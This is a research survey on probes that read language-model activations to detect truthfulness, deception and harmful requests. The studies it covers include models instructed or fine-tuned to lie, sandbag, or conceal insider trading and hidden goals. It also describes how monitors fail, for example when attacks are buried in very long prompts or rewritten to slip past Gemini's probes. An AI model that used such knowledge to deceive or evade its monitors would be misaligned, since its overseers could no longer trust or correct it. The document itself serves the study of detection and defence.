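This research began with a simpler property, whether a statement is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using labels. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote out each one twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". Exactly one version is true, so a probe's probabilities for the two versions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search, finds the direction that minimises

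$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all questions. The first term penalises inconsistent answers. The second penalises hesitant ones, since a probe that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. Before fitting, they also subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and did the same for "No", so that the direction could not simply detect the final word.

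Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The direction found in its activations remained accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after), so the activations contained correct answers that the model no longer gave.

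Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this method and a supervised probe from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The supervised probe, for instance, failed on statements containing the word "not". They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs. The consistency condition in the formula above illustrates the difficulty, since a direction for "commonly believed" would satisfy it about as well as a direction for "true". If most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation.

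In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed an explanation for why probes can fail on statements containing "not". In plain statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", truth correlates with how closely the city and the country are associated. In negated statements the correlation reverses, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false although Paris and France are closely associated. A probe trained only on plain statements can therefore learn the association instead of the truth. Training on both kinds of statement removes this shortcut, and it improved transfer. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly.

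To test whether the models use the direction, the researchers added it to the activations at the end of a statement and asked the model to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction fitted on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A logistic regression direction fitted on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two classified statements about equally well. However, a direction that separated probable from improbable text scored 0.70, so successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

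### False statements, lies and deception

A direction that tracked truth perfectly would still not be a deception detector. Marks and Tegmark explicitly leave deception out of their definition of truth, and they note that a model asked for a wrong answer may write "Paris is in Egypt" simply because it is following instructions. At least three properties need separating, and they come apart in ordinary cases:

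| Case | The statement is false | The model represents it as false | The model aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| A wrong answer the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| A false denial of insider trading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A true but misleading answer | No | No | Yes |

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, target the middle property, which they call a knowing falsehood and define as a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. This definition avoids having to establish intent, but it leaves out the last row of the table. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, so even a perfect detector of falsehoods could miss all of them.

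It is hard to label a reply as a lie, because somebody has to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the words automatically. Researchers usually check by asking the same question under neutral conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

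### Probes trained on instructed deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known deception probe, and Cooney and colleagues describe and repeat the method. The training data consists of short factual statements under two system prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to deceive. Each statement stops five words before its end, and the probe is trained on the last five remaining tokens. Most of these fragments contain nothing false yet, so the probe mainly learns how the instruction to deceive changes the model's state. A reply's score is the probe's average output over all the tokens in the reply.

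Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on four kinds of scenario that others have since reused. In Roleplaying, the model has an opportunity to lie in a simple situation. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already concealed this and is asked whether it traded on inside information. In Sandbagging, it is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

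They reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges a whole reply by its average token score, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the ordinary replies. A short reply contributes few tokens to the pool, so a group of short, high-scoring replies can push the real false-alarm rate above 1%. With the threshold set on whole replies, detection on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

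The corrected probe still detects most of the lies. But a monitor that really flagged 1% of ordinary replies would raise 10,000 false alarms per million, which could easily outnumber the true ones. Developers therefore mostly use a cheap probe to decide when to run a more expensive classifier, according to Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

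### From role-play to insider trading and sandbagging

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) measured how well a role-play probe works on the other three scenarios, and examined why it falls short. They averaged layer 15 activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each reply. GPT-4o labelled the replies honest, deceptive or ambiguous. Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving 231 of 371 role-play examples and 621 of 1,000 sandbagging examples, so the scores below apply only to the clearer cases.

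The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets themselves scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on Sandbagging, even though they used only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. These directions could therefore separate honest from deceptive replies in every target dataset, but training on role-play combined them badly.

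Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better set of components, starting with none and trying each of the 100 in turn. For each candidate, they trained a probe on role-play data alone, using the candidate and the components already chosen, and measured its AUROC on labelled examples from the target. They kept the component that raised AUROC most and repeated the process until no candidate raised it by more than 0.001. They used one part of the target data to choose the components and another to score the result. On average, they selected 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. On Report and Sandbagging, the resulting probes performed almost as well as those trained on the target data.

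The search uses labels from the target, so it yields an upper bound rather than a usable detector. For each target, it found a set of role-play directions that works, but it did not find one general set for deception. In the selections that Yoo and Skapars list, no component appears for all three targets, and the two insider-trading targets have none in common.

Keeping the components that the role-play probe weights most heavily, instead of searching for useful ones, did no better than using the full activations. The probe relies most on whatever separates lies from honest replies in role-play, including surface cues such as an explicit "No".

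Ranking the components by the weights of a probe trained on the target did no better overall. It did well on Insider Trading Report, worse than the search on Confirm, and below chance on Sandbagging. The selected components separate the target's classes well, but the final probe still learns its weights from role-play. For example, the ranking might select a component that is high for deliberate underperformance and low for role-played lies, because it is informative about the target. Training on role-play then gives that component a negative weight, so it lowers the probe's score for the replies it should flag. A component transfers only if it separates the classes in both datasets and in the same direction.

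Finally, they tried a method that needs no data from the target. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6. They kept the 19 that received a 6 in two separate runs and trained the role-play probe on those.

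| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from GPT-5-mini's ratings | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by search with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ratings closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. Insider Trading Confirm left little room for improvement, and most methods did about equally well on it. The 19 components also outperformed the 19 with the most variance and the 81 left over. The controls did not include random sets of 19, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from giving the probe fewer directions to overfit.

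The component descriptions suggest why the method helped much more with concealed insider trading than with deliberate underperformance. GPT-5-mini described one chosen component as denying and deflecting versus providing details, and another as hedged, defensive wording. Someone concealing an insider trade is likely to write in these ways. A deliberately wrong answer to a test question doesn't have to involve denial or hedging, so a probe built on such contrasts has little to detect.

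The ratings are noisy. One component received a 6 for a contrast between denying and admitting, and another received a 3 for almost the same contrast. A component about medical leave versus project updates received a 3, although the search had selected it for two targets. The study covers only one model, one layer and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any component while the model ran, so the descriptions show what kinds of text go with a component, but not whether the model uses it when it deceives.

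Mahadik and Skapars chose their directions before looking at any examples of deception. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They then computed principal components from the average activation for each character. Probes restricted to the first three components transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of five deception datasets, but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Ordinary probes evidently get part of their score on their training dataset from cues that don't carry over to others. The test sets were small, with 40 to 201 examples each.

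### New topics with the same lying template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports transfer between subjects that looks far better. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts each from geography, science and history, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token. A probe trained on lies in any one subject separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000.

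However, all the lies came from one role-play prompt that opened by proposing a fiction game, while all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. This difference remained when the subject changed from capitals to chemical symbols. A probe that detected the fiction game rather than lying would therefore have scored 1.000 in every cell of the table, just as a probe that detects format can appear to detect tests. Nyoma acknowledges this possibility.

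Two other details fit the same explanation. The AUROC between geography and science was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, where a model has hardly begun to process the meaning of a prompt. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments about factual questions. Their probes' accuracy was near random in early layers and peaked in the middle ones. The probes were also at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of Nyoma's, and exceeded 90% only in larger models trained to reason. The tasks differ, but near-perfect detection at every layer of such a small model suggests that the probe relies on an easy cue.

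Nyoma later varied the template by adding a second format, in which the model had to win a bluffing game by making the user believe a false answer it had invented. To compare models whose activations have different lengths, Nyoma replaced each activation with a list of its similarities to the activations of 48 fixed prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged an AUROC of 0.873 within a family of models and 0.821 between families. The probes therefore transferred, though imperfectly, between the two ways of lying, but both formats told the model to mislead.

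The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, so it is unclear how much of the transfer between model families depends on prompt length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2. But the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to a third model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every pair of honest and deceptive examples backwards. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually to the filler. Steering with the direction also failed. Adding it to honest runs produced no plausible false answer in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts.

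Transfer across topics therefore does not show that a probe will transfer across kinds of deception. The probe was unlikely to be using topic as a shortcut, and varying only the topic does not rule out the more likely ones. A better test would also include honest answers within the fiction game, or would hold out an entire kind of deception from training instead of a topic.

### Lies that please the user

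Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B across different topics and kinds of lie. Their main datasets contain true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others. They then built a set of sycophantic lies. The model first answered science and mathematics questions without context, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, hardly better than guessing.

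They also used statements following the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since the user now expects falsehoods, they labelled the *true* statements as lies. A probe trained with these labels scored 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below chance, as expected if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. A true statement in this setting may not deceive anyone and may only be a failure to play along. But anyone building a monitor would still have to decide how to treat such cases, because a probe for literal truth gives the opposite answer from a probe for honesty.

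The model may still have a general truth direction despite these failures. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did well on each of them. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that training on one domain finds a mixture of the two. Boxo and colleagues estimated the number of directions for deception by repeatedly fitting one, removing it and fitting another. They found between 20 and nearly 100, depending on the model. However, Ying and colleagues' probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind. They warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

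They could explain the pattern of transfer from the angles between probes. For two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, they computed

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the ordinary cosine, except that it gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary and ignores those along which they hardly vary at all. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Because $w_B$ is a probe trained on the target's own labels, the measure can explain why a probe failed but cannot warn of it in advance.

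Steering Llama-3.1-8B by moving its activations along directions specific to one domain slightly increased its preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions, by 0.05 in log-probability on average. Moving them along the general direction reduced this preference by 0.07. The direction that best detects many kinds of falsehood may therefore not be one that the model uses when it answers.

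### Benchmarks and what their labels mean

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, collects lies from models that were instructed to lie and from models that were trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors, including probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill, had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly classified as honest.

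Some of this may be due to errors in the benchmark. In one setting, a model under pressure gives a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge that it answers correctly in benign contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the reference answers. It disagreed with the reference answer for 13% of replies labelled honest and 34% of replies labelled as lies. If the reference answer is wrong, a reply labelled as a lie may be correct, and a probe that classifies it as honest is wrongly penalised. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affected published results.

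They built two test sets. The first contains about 5,000 replies to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, with motives ranging from pressure to role-play. On this set, a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 across the models tested and tended to do better in more capable ones. The second set uses 13 models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The models mention the behaviour in their written reasoning, which is the evidence that they know about it.

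Here the same type of probe fell in balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, because the probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50 when Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt instead to produce the denials about the user's gender. They also trained a second probe on lies about which country a city is in. For this probe, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. It did better, scoring 0.85 on the prompted denials and a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, so its drop does seem to come from the fine-tuning.

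Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve the problem with more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then a true or false reply. A truthful confession of a lie counts as honest, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting a lie earlier in the conversation. Almost none of the text came from the models they probed. Kirch and colleagues (2026) examined how well probes generalise when their training text was not written by the probed model, and Yoo and Skapars cite them for the finding that probes which appear strong on their own data can be unreliable on other data.

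The FIBS probes nevertheless carried over to several new settings, including agents with hidden side tasks. The hardest test used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of having a goal from its true ones, without access to the written reasoning. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. This probe was a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, not a linear probe, so the result does not show that a single direction would suffice.

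Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did as well as the probe. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Each model's false denials concerned the subject it had been fine-tuned on, while its honest denials concerned other subjects, so some of the probe's score could have come from responding to familiar training material rather than detecting lies.

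### A model that underperforms at mathematics

The probe clearly failed on only one of the eight, a model that deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English and denies doing so. The probe's AUROC on these denials was 0.63. The score is about as low on the Sandbagging set of Yoo and Skapars, although there the probe is applied to the underperforming reply itself rather than to a denial.

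Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly and the label was wrong, because the model may not believe that it underperforms when asked. Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths sandbaggers reasoned explicitly about underperforming on 94% of new problems, so this model plausibly has the knowledge that it is underperforming while it solves a problem, but could fail to recall it when answering a question about itself. As support, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming.

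The 0.93 may reflect an easier task rather than a belief that the model recalled because of the example. With the example in the context, the transcript itself contradicts the denial, and the probe was trained on contradictions of this kind. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence of what the model believes when it answers without the example, which the probe was supposed to provide.

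## Harmful requests: a direct comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders

A harmful request is easier to label than a lie, because the label depends on what the user asks for rather than on what the model believes. Developers also have an immediate use for a detector, because models still comply with some harmful requests, particularly disguised ones, and having a second language model read every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe adds very little, because the model has already computed the activations it uses. If SAE features made better detectors than probes, developers could put the improvement to use.

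### Sparse probes and spurious cues

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used this task to test whether SAEs justified the effort that they and others had put into them. They call an ordinary linear probe dense, because it gives a weight to every entry of the activation. It can therefore add up many faint cues that happen to accompany harm in the training data. A sparse probe instead uses a set $K$ of only $k$ SAE features:

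$$s = b + \sum_{j \in K} w_j f_j$$

If the dictionary contains features for concepts such as danger or violence, a probe restricted to a few of them should have little capacity to use minor spurious cues. The team therefore hoped that sparse probes would outperform dense ones on unfamiliar prompts. They did not expect this on familiar prompts, since a dense probe fits its direction to the labels.

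The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. To make the two classes harder to tell apart, Smith and colleagues disguised some of the harmful requests with text meant to get around a model's refusals. They also placed harmful requests inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a passage, so that some harmless prompts contained dangerous wording. A disguised request kept its "harmful" label even when the model complied, so the probe was trained to detect the user's intent rather than the model's refusal.

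For the transfer test, they held out two of the six disguises and two of the four harmless tasks. They also drew the underlying prompts from other sources: AdvBench, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. Where the disguises differed in strength, they trained on the weaker ones. This gave 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 familiar prompts for validation and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for the transfer test. All activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

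Before the comparison began, an SAE helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca was for question marks, because some of the Alpaca prompts were questions while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other differences in formatting, which also helped the dense probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, Smith and colleagues cite other researchers who found similar flaws in datasets without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

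### Near-perfect dense probes

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A sparse probe with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had hoped. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

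Limiting the number of features caused only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also trained an unrestricted linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the fine-tuned dictionary, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. A drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe misranks about one pair in twenty instead of one in a thousand.

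They offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. It may also be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, though that would make the dense probe's success on new prompts surprising. Or the relevant concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them imprecisely or missed some.

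Another explanation, which undermines the original argument for sparse probes, is that an SAE may represent spurious cues as cleanly as the concepts that matter. The question-mark feature is easy to read and separated the original datasets well, so a procedure that picks the few most predictive features would probably have chosen it. Readable features help a person notice a bad cue, but they do not stop the fitting procedure from using it.

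### The dispute over what the comparison tested

The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though this experiment alone would not have persuaded them. They also cite negative results on unlearning, steering and other probing tasks, including a wider test of SAE-based classifiers, and known faults such as absorption. A study of deception probes by Apollo Research had also found that linear probes did better than SAE features. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour, but they suspect that the field has over-invested in them. By December 2025, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems on which they could measure progress, as some members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

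Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that the experiment did not test how well SAEs represent concepts, because even a perfect dictionary might not yield sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, and that harmful intent is a concept people care about.

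Another reader in the discussion with Marks thought that the choice of task favoured probes. A linear probe is close to ideal for finding a human concept that has clean labels, whereas people value SAEs because they might find the concepts that the model itself uses. The model's nearest concept might have a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harm. A feature for that concept would then score lower than a direction fitted to the benchmark's labels, even if it described the model correctly. The reader suggested testing whether features predict the model's behaviour instead.

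On this view, SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. The same DeepMind team member partly agreed, saying that most of the interesting applications of SAEs involve discovery and generating hypotheses. Later work on single neurons, which also need no labels, fits the same pattern. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

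Marks himself attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unforeseen problems. He sees more promise in cases where researchers know about a spurious cue but cannot collect data that separates it from the real property. His earlier work used SAE features to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. A person read the features and chose which to exclude, a step the DeepMind experiment did not include. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. Another participant doubted that researchers would often lack the data to separate a cue from the real property if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

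### Probes that learn the wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report results in *False Sense of Security* that conflict with the claim that dense probes detect harmful intent almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each classifier learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

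They then trained a naive Bayes classifier without using the model's activations. It estimates the label from how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the two classes. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. The datasets evidently differ so much in wording that a nearly perfect score on them is only weak evidence that a probe has found harmful intent.

The probes performed much worse when Wang and colleagues tested them on other datasets. Probes trained on Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of harmful prompts, recognised between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. A threshold set too high can't fully explain these figures, although it could make a probe miss harmful prompts even if it ranked prompts correctly. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training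 data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, a probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

The question-mark feature suggests that the probe learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, which would produce this pattern. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, as do Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

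They did test whether probes respond to wording when the harm is gone. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned ones as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to change their sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had also learned individual words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

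The cleaned prompts are an imperfect control. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to prefer replacements that sounded like the original words, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the prompts are odd as a result, and a probe may handle odd text badly for reasons other than a reliance on wording. But the recovery after paraphrasing and the false alarms on ordinary questions are hard to explain unless the probes rely heavily on wording.

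### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams trained their probes on different contrasts and gave them different harmless prompts in the hardest tests.

| | Smith and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in training | HarmBench, plain and disguised | One of several collections, plain |
| Harmless prompts in training | Alpaca, and harmful text inside harmless tasks | Alpaca or Dolly |
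| Hardest harmless test prompts | Innocent requests that look harmful, and harmful text inside new harmless tasks | Harmful prompts with the dangerous words replaced |
| Score | AUROC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |

The DeepMind probe's training data included harmless prompts with dangerous wording, so treating that wording as proof of harm would have made the probe less accurate. In the data used by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, characteristic words and sentence patterns nearly always accompanied the harmful label, so training did not penalise a probe for relying on them. This is the same problem as in the toy example about format.

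The test data also differed less from the training data in the DeepMind study. HarmBench and AdvBench both contain direct harmful instructions, and the new harmless tasks, like the old ones, asked for an operation on a piece of text. A probe could have learned to recognise such tasks in general. The AUROC of 0.999 does rule out a large group of failures, because it could not have exceeded 0.95 if even 5% of the harmless prompts had scored above every harmful one. But Smith and colleagues did not test prompts that keep a harmful request's sentence pattern without its dangerous words, so their probe might still have failed on those.

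Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on superficial patterns is inherent in probing. That conclusion is too strong, because a DeepMind probe with better training data avoided several of the shortcuts they describe. Their own results also suggest that the problem lies in the training data. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on every dataset they tried. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they used the original prompts, which a word-counting classifier could also sort, rather than the cleaned ones.

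### The features behind a toxicity probe

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced a probe's cues inside the model instead of inferring them from the probe's mistakes. It used a cross-layer transcoder to calculate how much each sparse feature contributed to the probe's score on a given prompt. Researchers had previously used such tracing mainly to explain next-token predictions.

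One of their probes detects toxic language in Gemma-2-2B. They fitted it by difference of means on toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites, and it classified 90.0% of held-out sentences correctly at layer 22. Two features from the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Each appeared in roughly half of the prompts and shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points.

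Palit and colleagues paired each offensive sentence with a polite rewrite so that the probe could not rely on the topic, and they argue that this isolates the intent to harm. However, the two sentences differ mainly in their offensive words, which leaves vocabulary as the obvious cue. One would expect a probe trained on such pairs to rely largely on a detector for insults. It may be adequate for finding rude language, but it would be poor at detecting a politely worded request for help with a crime.

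Even the label "expletives and slurs" is uncertain. The feature also appeared in 87 of 100 film reviews that the researchers used for a sentiment probe, almost equally strongly in positive and negative ones. They suggest that in these reviews it responds to the style of film reviewing.

Palit and colleagues removed the traced features to test whether these features produce the probe's score. Removing the features that contributed only to the score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8. The researchers take this as evidence that models represent concepts and generate text by separate mechanisms. But they had sorted the features by whether each one influences the score, the next token or both, so much of this separation follows from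 the sorting. Removing the features that contributed to both lowered the score by 66 points and changed the next token in 38% of cases, so the two mechanisms also share important parts.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has since put probes into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that monitor prompts to Gemini for attempted cyberattacks. Attackers' prompts are hard to identify because defenders ask much the same questions and ordinary programmers ask similar ones. The training data therefore included ordinary traffic and expert-selected security questions that are harmless but resemble attacks.

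Prompt length caused a problem that short test prompts would never reveal. A standard linear probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. When Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts full of computer code, the averaging probe missed 99% of them.

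Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but a long prompt then offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a false alarm. Their preferred design first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a value $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. It then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

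The probe uses ten such sets of weights, called heads. It is no longer linear, so it does not correspond to a single direction in the model. The table compares it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used to classify each prompt as an attack or not.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known disguises missed | Newly rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
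|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe (weights all tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Preferred probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

None of the probes had been trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on them also fixed the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The preferred probe has a similar overall error to the language models and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many legitimate users.

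Probes also work well with language models in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the error bars overlap. A cascade suits a probe that ranks most prompts correctly but is unreliable near its threshold.

Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. For the "newly rewritten" column, another language model rephrased each attack less obviously, and a check confirmed that the resulting answers were still harmful. The preferred probe missed 42.5% of these rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only users' prompts, not the model's replies, and their main experiments covered only cyberattacks.

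### Translating activations into text

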